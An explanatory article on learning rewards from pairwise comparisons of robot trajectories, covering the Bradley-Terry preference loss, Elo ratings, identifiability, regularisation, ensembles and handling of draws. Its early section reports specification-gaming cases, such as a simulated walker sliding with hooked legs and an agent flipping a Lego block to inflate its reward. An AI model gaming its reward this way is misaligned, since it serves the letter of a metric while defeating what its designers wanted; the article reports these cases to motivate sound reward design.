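# Learning rewards from pairwise comparisons of trajectories: the Bradley-Terry loss and Elo ratings

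## Why learn a reward from comparisons of behaviour?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. A programmer normally writes the formula for that reward. Learning from pairwise comparisons is a technique for tasks where nobody knows how to write the formula. A judge watches two recordings of the program's behaviour and picks the better one. A second program uses many such choices to infer a reward that would explain them, and the first program then trains on that reward. The judge may be a person, an expert in the task, a script that stands in for a person, or another AI model.

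### A robot learning to walk

The Farama Foundation's *Walker2D*, a standard practice task, simulates a two-dimensional, two-legged robot with seven body parts and six hinges. The *agent* is the program that controls the robot. The *state* is the robot's situation at a given moment, described here by 17 numbers: the height and tilt of the torso, the angles of the six hinges, and nine velocities. (Strictly, these numbers are an observation, a partial view of the state, because they leave out how far the robot has travelled.) An *action* is six numbers between −1 and 1, one turning force for each hinge, and the agent chooses a new action every 0.008 seconds.

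The robot chooses its actions by a rule called the *policy*. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) defines a policy as a function that maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. Before training, the policy is more or less random and the robot falls over.

A *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of states and actions from one attempt. The walker's attempts last at most 1,000 steps, which is eight seconds of simulated time, and end early if the robot falls. A *segment* is a short piece cut from a trajectory. For example, one second of walking is a segment of 125 steps.

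The *reward* is a number attached to each step. For the walker, a programmer wrote it by hand:

$$r = 1 + v - 0.001\,\lVert a \rVert^2$$

The 1 is a bonus for staying up, which the robot gets while its torso is at an acceptable height and within one radian of upright. The $v$ is its forward speed in metres per second. The last term is a small penalty for effort, where $\lVert a \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squares of the six forces. The penalty is at most 0.006 per step. The *return* is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory or segment. A robot that stands still for the full eight seconds has a return of about 1,000, and one that walks at a metre per second without falling has about 2,000. The goal of training is to find a policy with a high expected return. Many textbooks shrink later rewards by a discount factor, but the plain sum used here has no discounting.

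### Why not write the reward by hand?

The maintainers had to fix even the walker's seemingly harmless formula. Until version 5, the simulation added the bonus for staying upright on every step, including steps when the robot was no longer upright. The formula is also only a rough description of walking, since it rewards being upright, moving to the right and not straining, but has no term for alternating the legs.

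Learners exploit such gaps. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes another simulated robot, also meant to walk, that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 such cases. In one, the task was to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and the reward was the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. Fixing that reward takes at least two more conditions (the top face must be above the bottom face, and the bottom face must line up with the top of the blue block), and a designer can easily forget one. Krakovna and colleagues also say that the problem gets worse as learning algorithms improve, because a stronger algorithm may find a loophole that a weaker one would miss.

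For other goals, we don't have even a first draft of a reward function to repair. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. In the same paper, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Anyone can recognise a backflip, but it is hard to express as a function of joint angles and velocities.

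One way round the difficulty is to infer the reward from a person's demonstration of the task. This works only if someone can demonstrate the task well, which is hard when the machine has many joints and a nonhuman body. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) also reports that the learner struggles to outperform its teacher, and that people often demonstrate something other than what they would want the machine to do. Judging behaviour takes less skill, since someone who could never control six joints at once can still tell whether a machine is walking or stumbling.

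### Why compare instead of scoring?

To score clips well out of ten, a judge has to apply the same scale across hundreds of them, but a shuffle that earned a seven in the first hour, when the robot mostly fell, may look like a four once the robot has begun to walk. Comparing two clips requires no such scale. Christiano and colleagues report that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially on the robot tasks.

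That observation comes from practice. The paper's controlled experiment instead tested whether a learner does better with comparisons or with exact total rewards, both supplied by a script with access to the true reward. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much that the totals were hard to predict. On Atari video games, neither kind of feedback was consistently better. The case for comparisons therefore rests partly on how people judge behaviour and partly on the scale of the rewards, and the second reason depends on the task.

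Statisticians had already used paired comparisons in food tasting. *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) recommends the method for experiments with no natural measuring scale. Bradley became interested in it through sensory testing, where tasters judge more easily and tire less when they have few samples in front of them.

### The loop

Christiano and colleagues arranged the work as a cycle, and most later systems that learn a reward from comparisons follow some version of it.

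1. **The agent acts.** The policy drives the robot and produces trajectories. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the return, using the current estimate of the reward.
2. **A judge compares.** The system cuts pairs of segments from the trajectories and shows them as two short clips, each one to two seconds long. The judge picks one, calls them equal, or declines to compare them.
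3. **The system refits the reward model.** A *reward model* is a function with adjustable parameters, usually a neural network, that assigns a reward to each state and action. The system adjusts the parameters to agree with the verdicts collected so far, and the agent goes on training with the new rewards.

These steps run in parallel, so the agent does not have to wait for the judge. The reward model makes learning from human judgements practical, because an agent of this kind may need thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could watch. In the 2017 experiments, the judges gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's experience, and the reward model supplied feedback on the rest by generalising from the clips that people had seen.

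The length of the clips was a compromise. Judges spent most of their time on very short clips working out what was going on, while the time they needed for longer clips grew in proportion to length. Christiano and colleagues aimed for the shortest clip for which judging time was still proportional to length. Their judges took three to five seconds to compare an average pair.

The judge has to keep comparing clips because the agent's behaviour keeps changing. The earliest clips come from an untrained policy and show a robot flailing. Once the robot can stand, it reaches states that no early clip contained, and the reward model's predictions for those states are unreliable. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the beginning, an agent playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to very long rallies.

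They also had to alter the robot tasks. They removed the penalty for effort, because a person watching a video cannot see how hard a motor is working. They also stopped ending the attempt when the robot fell, because that would hint that falling is bad, and they wanted the agent to learn this only from the judge.

### From verdicts to numbers

A single comparison of two clips shows which one the judge prefers, but not by how much. Repeated comparisons do show this, provided that judges are a little unreliable. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from the fact that one observer, shown the same pair of handwriting samples on different occasions, does not always give the same answer. The proportion of answers favouring one sample measures how far apart the two are in quality. If observers prefer sample A to sample B 99 times in 100, the samples are far apart, whereas 55 times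 in 100 means they are close.

Turning the one into the other takes a curve, and the usual choice is the *logistic function*,

$$\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}},$$

which converts any number, positive or negative, into a probability between 0 and 1. Here $x$ is the score of A minus the score of B, and $\sigma(x)$ is the probability that the judge prefers A. To go back from a probability $p$ to a difference in scores, take the *odds*, $p/(1-p)$, and then their natural logarithm. The result is the *log-odds*:

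$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = x.$$

| Score of A minus score of B (= log-odds) | Odds that the judge prefers A | Probability that the judge prefers A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 3 | 20.1 to 1 | 95% |

Each extra point of difference multiplies the odds by $e$, about 2.72. Negative differences mirror positive ones, so a clip that is one point worse wins 27% of the time. The curve flattens as the difference grows. The first point raises the probability of winning by 23 percentage points and the third raises it by only seven, so distinguishing a gap of three from a gap of four takes many more verdicts than distinguishing a gap of one from no gap.

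The *Bradley-Terry model* assumes that each item has one score and that preferences follow this curve. If A is one point above B, and B is one point above C, then A is two points above C, and the model predicts that a judge who has never seen A and C together will choose A 88% of the time. Real judges may not match this prediction, so the assumption is a substantial one. The exact shape of the curve matters less. Thurstone used the normal distribution (the bell curve), and according to Bradley the two versions give very similar results in applications.

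A segment's score is its return, the sum of the rewards that the reward model assigns along the clip. The scale of these rewards is fitted to how often judges prefer one clip to another, so it can differ from the scale of the hand-written formula. Under that formula, one second of walking at a metre per second scores about 125 points more than one second of standing still. With a gap that large, the logistic function would predict that the judge practically always chooses the walking clip. If real judges choose it 88% of the time, the fitted gap is about two.

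### From handwriting to robots

The mathematics is much older than its use in learning agents. Thurstone published the law of comparative judgment in 1927, using handwriting, children's drawings and lifted weights as examples. A year later the mathematician Ernst Zermelo used what is now called the Bradley-Terry model to rate players in chess tournaments. Glickman recounts in *Introductory note to 1928* that the field then lay mostly dormant for about 25 years. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at the model again in 1952, apparently without knowing of Zermelo's paper. One of their examples was roast pork from pigs on three diets, where one taster chose the first diet in one comparison out of ten and the other taster chose it in seven out of ten. In the early 1960s American chess players began to use a rating system devised by Arpad Elo, a physics professor. Glickman traces it to the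 same probability model, simplified so that officials could keep up with large numbers of players whose strength was changing. Kaufmann and colleagues date preference-based reinforcement learning to two independent papers published in 2011. In 2012 Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, had an expert compare pairs of short runs that began in the same state, though the expert was a program with a target policy built in, and they inferred that policy instead of a reward. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues introduced deep neural networks, human judges who were paid, and clips that could start in any state.

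Since then, the best-known use of the technique has been training language models, which is a special case. In Lambert's account, the prompt serves as the starting state, the whole answer counts as a single action, and the reward model gives it a single reward. In the standard set-up, the answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next, so each trajectory is one step long, and the judge compares two answers to the same prompt. The walker is the more general case, because each judgement covers hundreds of actions and gives no direct evidence about which of them the judge liked.

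### Two ways to use a verdict

Christiano and colleagues liken their learned reward to Elo's chess ratings. The difference between two clips' predicted rewards estimates the chance that a person prefers one to the other, just as the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. Elo, however, described his ratings as "a measuring tool, not a device of reward or punishment" (quoted in History Hit's *Who Was Chess Master Arpad Elo*).

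If the likeness holds, a system can learn from the judgements in two ways. It can store them all and look for the scores that best explain them together, as Bradley and Terry did with their pork. Or it can treat each trajectory as a player in a tournament, adjust two ratings slightly after each judgement, and then discard the judgement, much as a chess federation does after a game. Which method is better for an agent that needs a reward it can train on while judgements are still coming in, when some of them will be draws, mistakes or contradictions?

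## How does the Bradley-Terry loss turn comparisons into a reward function?

Bradley and Terry gave each pork diet its own score. In reward learning, the scores come from the reward model, so we fit them to the verdicts by adjusting that model.

### From rewards to probabilities

Let $r_\theta(s,a)$ be the reward that the model assigns to action $a$ in state $s$. The symbol $\theta$ stands for all the adjustable parameters, which in a neural network are its weights. The score of segment $A$ is its return under the model:

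$$R_\theta(A) = \sum_{t} r_\theta(s_t^A, a_t^A).$$

The Bradley-Terry model then gives the probability $p$ that the judge prefers $A$ to $B$:

$$p = \sigma\big(R_\theta(A) - R_\theta(B)\big) = \frac{e^{R_\theta(A)}}{e^{R_\theta(A)} + e^{R_\theta(B)}}.$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{R_\theta(A)}$ gives the logistic form. Christiano and colleagues used the fraction in 2017, and *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as the common choice. Economists have long used the same formula, called the binary logit, for choices between two options. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) points out that the options here are segments.

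The sum has no discount factor, so a stumble at the start of a clip counts as much as one at the end. Christiano and colleagues note that discounting would also be reasonable. Using a sum assumes that people judge clips by something like a sum, which is an empirical question.

### Why the logistic curve?

One justification for the curve assumes that the judge perceives each clip's score with a random error and picks the clip whose perceived score is higher. The distribution of the errors then determines the curve. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats perceived quality as a random variable and obtains the Bradley-Terry model as the special case in which the errors follow a *Gumbel distribution* of fixed width. This distribution has the shape of a lopsided bell with a long right tail, and statisticians use it to model extremes such as the highest flood of the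 year. The probability that a standard Gumbel error is below $x$ is $\exp(-e^{-x})$.

The derivation takes a few lines. Write $a = e^{R(A)}$ and $b = e^{R(B)}$. The probability density of A's perceived score at the value $s$ is $a e^{-s} \exp(-a e^{-s})$, and the probability that B's perceived score is below $s$ is $\exp(-b e^{-s})$. If the two errors are independent, A wins with probability

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} a e^{-s}\, e^{-(a+b)e^{-s}}\, ds = \int_0^\infty a\, e^{-(a+b)u}\, du = \frac{a}{a+b},$$

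where the middle step substitutes $u = e^{-s}$. The result is the Bradley-Terry formula.

Thurstone assumed normally distributed errors instead. The difference between two independent normal errors is also normal, so the probability becomes

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{R(A)-R(B)}{\sqrt{2}\,\tau}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of each error. With a suitable $\tau$, this curve stays within one percentage point of the logistic one. The difference lies in the tails. When one clip is six points better, the logistic model expects the worse clip to win about once in 400 comparisons, and the matching normal model expects it about once in 4,700. A single careless verdict on an obvious pair therefore disturbs a Thurstone fit more.

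The other justification is an axiom of choice that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959, and it does not involve noise. Under this axiom, the odds of choosing clip A over clip B do not depend on which other clips are available. When a judge chooses among A, B and C, the odds of A over C must equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. By the axiom, the same odds hold when the judge sees only two clips at a time. If the odds are 3 to 1 for A over B and 2 to 1 for B over C, then they are 6 to 1 for A over C.

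We can define the strength $v(A)$ of a clip A as its odds against a reference clip Z, which can be any clip. The odds of A against B are then $v(A)/v(B)$, so A wins with probability $v(A)/(v(A)+v(B))$. Setting $v(A) = e^{R(A)}$ gives the Bradley-Terry model again. According to *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022), choice rules of this kind are common in economics and psychology.

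Both arguments concern the score of a whole clip. Neither implies that the score is a sum over steps, which is an additional assumption.

### The preference loss

A good reward model assigns high probability to the verdicts that the judge actually gave. For each comparison, let $\mu = 1$ if the judge preferred A and $\mu = 0$ if the judge preferred B. (Christiano and colleagues record a draw as $\mu = 1/2$.) If the verdicts are independent, the probability of the whole collection is the product of their separate probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign turns a quantity to maximise into one to minimise. The result is the *preference loss*:

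$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{\text{comparisons}} \big[\,\mu \ln p + (1-\mu)\ln(1-p)\,\big].$$

Lambert warns that maximising the average probability of the verdicts is not the same as maximising their average log-probability. Suppose that a judge who sees the same two clips many times prefers A in 70% of the showings, and let $p$ be the model's probability that A wins. The average probability, $0.7p + 0.3(1-p)$, is highest at $p = 1$, so a model trained to maximise it would learn that A always wins. The average log-probability is highest at $p = 0.7$, so maximising it recovers how often the judge prefers A. The size of the rewards depends on that frequency.

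To lower the loss, the training program needs its gradient, the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest. The derivative of $\ln\sigma(x)$ is $1-\sigma(x)$, so for a single comparison

$$\nabla_\theta L = -(\mu - p)\,\big[\nabla_\theta R_\theta(A) - \nabla_\theta R_\theta(B)\big].$$

The program moves the parameters a small distance in the opposite direction. The factor $\mu - p$ is the surprise, the actual result minus the expected one. The term in square brackets is the difference between the two segments' gradients, the direction of parameter change that most quickly raises A's score relative to B's. If the model gives A a 99% chance and A wins, the surprise is 0.01 and the parameters hardly move. If B wins, they move 99 times as far in the other direction.

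### A worked example

Suppose the reward model is a lookup table with two entries, 0.5 for a step forward and 0 for a stumble. Clip A has two steps forward, for a return of 1.0. Clip B has a step forward and a stumble, for a return of 0.5. The returns differ by 0.5, so the model gives A a probability of $\sigma(0.5) = 0.622$ of being preferred. The table shows what happens after each possible verdict, with a learning rate (the multiplier on each update) of 0.1.

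| | Judge prefers A | Judge prefers B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of this verdict under the model | 0.622 | 0.378 |
| Loss | 0.474 | 0.974 |
| Surprise, $\mu - p$ | +0.378 | −0.622 |
| New reward for a step forward | 0.538 | 0.438 |
| New reward for a stumble | −0.038 | 0.062 |
| New probability that the judge prefers A | 0.640 | 0.593 |

Clip A has one more step forward than clip B and one fewer stumble. The update depends only on these differences, because the step forward that both clips contain cancels out.

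The method assigns credit to individual steps even though the judge only compares whole clips. Each comparison raises the reward of every step in the winning clip and lowers the reward of every step in the losing clip. Steps that don't affect the judge's choice appear about equally often on both sides, so over many comparisons their gains and losses roughly cancel. A harmless twitch that accompanies most forward movements will pick up some undeserved reward until the judge sees clips in which the two occur separately.

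With repeated training on the same two clips, the gap between their scores stops changing once the upward and downward pushes balance. If the judge prefers A in three showings out of four, the three wins push the gap up by $3(1-p)$ and the one loss pushes it down by $p$. These are equal at $p = 0.75$, which corresponds to a gap of $\ln 3$, or about 1.1 points. More generally, when every item has its own score, the best fit makes each item's expected number of wins equal its actual number.

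The loss is convex when the reward is a table or a weighted sum of fixed features, because the model is then a special case of logistic regression, as Butler and Whelan observe in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*. Convexity means that training can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. This guarantee doesn't hold for a neural network. Yang and colleagues regain it for part of their method by first training a network to describe states and actions without any rewards, then freezing it and fitting only a vector of a few hundred numbers to the judgements.

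### What the comparisons leave undetermined

Even unlimited comparisons may fit many reward functions equally well. The table model shows why. The gap between two clips is

$$R(A) - R(B) = \sum_k \big(n_k(A) - n_k(B)\big)\, r_k,$$

where $n_k(A)$ is the number of steps of kind $k$ in clip A and $r_k$ is the reward for such a step. Any change to the rewards that leaves all these gaps alone has no effect on the loss.

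Adding a constant to the reward at every step changes the predicted preference only when the clips differ in length. For example, adding 0.1 raises the return of a 125-step clip by 12.5 and that of a 100-step clip by 10. The longer clip gains 2.5 points on the shorter one, enough to raise its predicted chance of being preferred from 50% to 92%. Comparisons between clips of unequal length therefore determine the constant, but only if the judge really adds up rewards. If a judge calls two clips of the same steady walk equally good although one is 25 steps longer, that judgement pulls the average reward for the walk to zero. Knox and colleagues assume clips of equal length, which avoids this problem but leaves the constant undetermined.

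Whether a free constant does any harm depends on the task. If every attempt lasts 1,000 steps, the constant adds the same amount to every return, so the best policy stays the same. If a fall ends the attempt, the constant can reverse the goal. For example, if 3 is subtracted from the walker's hand-written reward at every step, walking at a metre per second earns about −1 per step, and a robot that can go no faster gets the highest return by falling immediately. Knox and colleagues prove that when attempts from the same state can differ in length, the summed-reward model is not guaranteed to produce a reward with the right optimal policies. In the robot tasks of Christiano and colleagues, a fall no longer ended the attempt, so the constant was harmless.

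Two reward functions can differ only in when they reward the walker. One could reward each centimetre as the walker covers it, while the other gives no reward until the last step and then rewards the whole distance. Both give any complete attempt the same return, so comparisons of complete attempts cannot distinguish them. Comparisons of one-second clips can, because most clips do not contain the last step.

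*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly how much freedom comparisons leave in a discounted reward function. One change they leave open is *potential shaping*, which replaces each reward $r$ by $r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $s'$ is the state after the action. When the discounted rewards along a whole trajectory are summed, the added terms cancel except the one for the starting state. If $\Phi$ is the same in all starting states, every trajectory's total therefore shifts by the same amount, and comparisons of whole trajectories are unaffected. Comparisons also do not determine the rewards for steps that the agent can never reach.

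Potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal, but it can change how quickly an agent finds one. In Christiano and colleagues' robot tasks, agents trained on a reward learned from 1,400 scripted comparisons did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. They suggest that the learned reward may have been better shaped, because it gave credit to behaviour that usually comes just before a high reward.

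Skalse and colleagues show that the ambiguity disappears, except for impossible steps, if the judge compares fragments of every length. Their proof allows comparisons between a single step and an empty fragment. An empty fragment has a return of zero, so the log-odds of preferring the step would equal its reward. No real judge could make that comparison, so the result is best read as an upper limit on what comparisons could provide.

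Some versions of the model, including that of Yang and colleagues, divide the gap between the two clips' rewards by a *temperature* that represents how erratic the judge is. Doubling both the temperature and all the rewards gives the same probabilities, so the comparisons cannot determine both the temperature and the scale of the rewards. Setting the temperature to 1 fixes the scale. If two judges value every clip equally but one is more erratic, the erratic judge's verdicts then produce smaller rewards.

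As with Thurstone's handwriting samples, we can infer the distances between clips only from the judge's inconsistencies, so a perfectly reliable judge reveals only their order. The order is not enough when actions have uncertain results. Suppose that falling is worth 0, shuffling 1 and running 3, and that an attempt to run ends in a fall half the time. Trying to run is worth 1.5 on average, so the robot should run. If shuffling were worth 2, the order would be the same, but the robot should shuffle. Skalse and colleagues caution that recovering the distances from an erratic judge depends heavily on unlimited data and on the errors having exactly the assumed form.

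The loss doesn't determine the difference in reward between groups of options that the judge never compares with each other. Language models are the usual example. The judge never compares answers to different prompts, so adding any amount to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change the loss. Rawat gives a numerical example in which an operator decides whether to keep or replace an engine with low or high mileage. Both columns of rewards below predict the same verdicts as long as the judge compares only actions available in the same state.

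| Mileage | Action | Original reward | Alternative reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Keep | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Low | Replace | −0.50 | −1.26 |
| High | Keep | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| High | Replace | −0.50 | −0.40 |

In both columns, keeping the engine earns 1.5 points more than replacing it at low mileage and 0.7 more at high mileage. But in the alternative column, an engine with high mileage earns more than one with low mileage, so an agent that plans ahead has less reason to replace it. This difference in levels does no harm to a language model in the standard set-up, where trajectories are one step long, but it can lead a walking robot to choose the wrong actions. Comparing clips that start in different states helps fix the reward levels of those states relative to each other. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes more generally that scores are comparable only between items, or features of items, connected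 by similar training comparisons.

### When no best fit exists

Sometimes the loss has no minimum. If A beats B in all five of their comparisons, the loss is $5\ln(1+e^{-x})$, where $x$ is A's score minus B's. The loss is 1.57 at $x = 1$, 0.034 at $x = 5$ and 0.0002 at $x = 10$. Increasing $x$ always lowers the loss, so the scores keep moving apart for as long as training continues.

The exact condition for a best fit when each item has its own score dates from a 1957 paper by L. R. Ford. As Yan (2014) states it in *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails*, however the items are split into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten some item in the other at least once. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) confirms that this condition is necessary and sufficient for a single, finite best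 fit once a rule such as "the scores sum to zero" fixes the free constant.

One undefeated or winless item is enough to violate this condition. This happened in the 2008 American football season, when the Detroit Lions lost every game. Thurstone's model fails on the same data, so changing the curve doesn't help. A different failure occurs when judges never compare the items in one group with those in another. The scores within each group may then be fine, but the data don't determine the distance between the groups. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) stresses that no amount of further data of the same kind will help.

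Repeating each comparison does help with lopsided results, since even a weak item eventually wins one. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) gives a bound. If the comparisons link all $n$ items, and judges see each linked pair at least $m$ times, a best fit exists with probability at least

$$1 - n(n-1)\left(\frac{\kappa}{1+\kappa}\right)^{m},$$

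where $\kappa$ is the strength of the strongest item divided by that of the weakest. For ten items spread over three points, the bound reaches 95% at 155 judgements per pair. It is a cautious figure, because it treats every pair as if it were the most lopsided one.

Reward learning falls far short of such numbers. If the system cuts new clips for every query, each clip appears in only one comparison and is either undefeated or winless, so fitting a separate score to each clip would not work. A shared reward model makes the problem tractable because a comparison involving one clip changes the scores of all clips with similar steps. However, according to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), the classical theory does not apply directly to a single network that scores everything.

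The rewards can still drift to infinity. If a network's rewards agree with every verdict, doubling them all doubles every gap and lowers the loss. A large network can often fit every verdict in a small collection, including the mistaken ones. If a scripted judge always picks the clip with the higher true return, even the true reward function doesn't minimize the loss, because multiplying it by ten lowers the loss further.

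### Regularisation

The usual remedy is *regularisation*, which adds a term to the loss that penalises extreme parameters. In the example of five straight wins, adding 0.1 times the square of the gap moves the minimum to a gap of 2.3 points, which gives A a 91% chance of winning. After 50 straight wins, the minimum is at 4.1 points, or 98%. The estimated gap stays finite but still grows with more wins.

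Yan achieves much the same by adding a small fictitious number of wins, $\varepsilon$, to both sides of every pair that judges have compared. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, five wins to none becomes 5.5 to 0.5, a gap of 2.4 points. In one of Yan's examples, two of four items never beat either of the other two. The ranking was the same for every $\varepsilon$ from 0.001 to 2, but the distance between the top and bottom items shrank from 7.6 points to 0.7. A football league may need only the ranking, but an agent that has to weigh risks also needs the distances, which here depend mostly on the analyst's choice of $\varepsilon$. An earlier method, which also added wins to pairs that nobody had compared, could change the ranking too.

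Christiano and colleagues used neural networks and penalised the sum of the squared weights. They adjusted the penalty's strength during training to keep the loss on held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training comparisons. A higher ratio suggests that the network is memorising the training verdicts, while a lower ratio suggests that the penalty is too strong. On some tasks they also used *dropout*, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it doesn't rely too much on any one part.

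Overfitting to scarce judgements remains a problem. Yang and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry reward for two simulated walking tasks and compared it with the true reward. The learned values bunched together in the middle of the range, and agents guided by the learned reward earned substantially lower returns than agents guided by the true one. This suggests that the model did more than shrink the true rewards by a constant factor, which would not have changed the best policy.

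### Ensembles and normalisation

Christiano and colleagues trained an *ensemble*, usually of three networks, and averaged their rewards. They trained each network on its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement, so some comparisons appeared several times and others not at all. The networks tend to give similar rewards for familiar behaviour and different rewards elsewhere, and averaging reduces the effect of any one network's errors.

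Christiano and colleagues normalised each network's rewards before averaging them, shifting them to a mean of zero and scaling them to a fixed standard deviation. Each network's additive constant and scale are partly accidental, so without this step, a network whose rewards happened to be ten times as large would dominate the average.

A steady reward scale also helps the agent. Multiplying all rewards by ten doesn't change the best policy, but it makes the updates of many learning algorithms ten times as large and weakens any fixed exploration bonus. Christiano and colleagues used a standard deviation of 1 for the robots and 0.05 for the Atari games, where the smaller value let them keep their settings from training with the real reward. Shifting the mean to zero is safe only because all their attempts had the same length. In a task that ends when the robot falls, the shift could make falling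 earn more total reward than staying upright.

The following pseudocode combines these parts. The loss uses the raw rewards, whose differences are log-odds. The agent receives the normalised average, so the differences between its rewards are no longer log-odds.

```
function segment_return(network, segment):
    return the sum of network(s, a) over all steps (s, a) in segment

function fit(comparisons):           # each one is (A, B, mu)
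    ensemble = empty list
    repeat 3 times:
        sample   = draw len(comparisons) comparisons, with replacement
        held_out = the comparisons that sample missed
        network  = a new neural network with random weights
        penalty  = a small positive number

        repeat for many small batches from sample:
            loss = penalty * (sum of squared weights)
            for each (A, B, mu) in the batch:
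                gap  = segment_return(network, A)
                       - segment_return(network, B)
                loss = loss + mu * log(1 + exp(-gap))
                            + (1 - mu) * log(1 + exp(gap))
            move the weights a small step against the gradient of loss

            if the average preference loss on held_out is
                    over 1.5 times that on sample:  raise penalty
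                    under 1.1 times that on sample: lower penalty

        m, d = mean and standard deviation of network(s, a)
               over the agent's recent steps
        add (network, m, d) to ensemble
    return ensemble

function reward_for_agent(ensemble, s, a):
    return the average of (network(s, a) - m) / d over the ensemble
```

The expression $\ln(1+e^{-x})$ equals $-\ln\sigma(x)$. For the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues trained on only the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that clips of current behaviour had enough influence.

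The loss is simpler for language models because each answer gets one score, so there is no sum over steps. The core of the loss fits on one line of code. According to Lambert, the most common way to guard against overfitting in this setting is to train on the comparisons only once.

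## How should draws and graded judgements be counted?

A judge may not simply pick a winner because the clips look equally good, because one is only slightly better, or because the judge can't compare them, for example when one shows the robot walking and the other shows it getting up from the floor.

Christiano and colleagues recorded a draw as $\mu = 1/2$ and left incomparable pairs out of the data, which is now the common rule. The two answers need different treatment because a label of 1/2 means the clips are equally good. If the system recorded the walking clip and the getting-up clip as a draw, the reward model would learn to value them equally, although the judge expressed no such opinion. Leaving the pair out avoids this error, but it leaves a gap in the data if judges keep declining to compare the same sort of clip.

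Their judges had no way to answer "slightly better".

### What a label of one half does

The preference loss accepts any label between 0 and 1. For one pair with label $q$ and score difference $x$, its slope is $\sigma(x) - q$, which is the surprise with its sign reversed. The slope is zero when $\sigma(x) = q$, or $x = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, so a soft label pulls the score difference towards the label's log-odds. A label of 0.9 pulls it towards 2.2 points, a label of 0.7 towards 0.85, and a draw, labelled 0.5, towards zero.

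A draw pushes the score difference by the average of the pushes from a win and a loss, and Elo's chess ratings count draws the same way. Suppose the reward model scores clip A three points above clip B, which gives A a 95% chance of winning. A win for A would push the difference up with a force of 0.05, a loss would push it down with a force of 0.95, and a draw would push it down with a force of 0.45. A draw between clips with equal scores changes nothing.

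Draws also help keep rewards from drifting to infinity. The loss on a draw, unlike the loss on a win, is lowest at a finite difference in reward, so a network can't keep lowering the loss just by scaling up all its rewards.

If every verdict is a draw, the best fit is a constant reward. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* by training two small language models as reward models on 32,768 comparisons and varying the share of draws from none to all. A larger reward model supplied the labels in place of people. When every label was a draw, accuracy on held-out pairs was 34% for one model and 48% for the other, and the loss settled at 0.693, or $\ln 2$, which is the loss of a model that gives every pair even odds.

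When a quarter of the comparisons were draws, accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source was about one percentage point higher than with no draws, which is within the usual variation between runs. Results on a separate benchmark showed no consistent pattern. The predicted probabilities clearly improved. Measured against the labelling model's own probabilities, the loss fell from 1.04 to 0.33 for one model and from 6.48 to 0.60 for the other, so the draws mainly reduced overconfidence. This agrees with a remark by Christiano and colleagues that they found draws informative in their Atari experiments, as long as they were not too common. In those experiments, both clips often scored nothing, and the scripted judge labelled the pair a draw.

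### Giving draws their own probability

The Bradley-Terry model has no draw outcome, so labelling a draw as one half is a workaround. Two extensions from statistics give draws their own probability, and Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) compare them in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. Here $d$ is A's score minus B's.

P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper reasoned in 1967 that a judge's senses may be too blunt to detect a small difference. In their model, the judge perceives $d$ plus a random error and declares a draw if the result lies within a threshold, $\ln\theta$, of zero. With logistic errors, this gives

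$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma(d - \ln\theta), \qquad P(\text{B wins}) = \sigma(-d - \ln\theta),$$

and a draw takes the remaining probability. When $\theta = 1$ there are no draws, and the Bradley-Terry model returns. Two equal clips draw with probability $(\theta-1)/(\theta+1)$.

Roger Davidson started in 1970 from Luce's axiom instead. Under that axiom, the option of a draw should not disturb the odds of A winning against B winning. Davidson's model gives the three outcomes the weights

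$$\text{A wins: } e^{R(A)}, \qquad \text{B wins: } e^{R(B)}, \qquad \text{draw: } \delta\, e^{(R(A)+R(B))/2},$$

and each probability is the outcome's weight divided by the sum of all three. Two equal clips draw with probability $\delta/(2+\delta)$.

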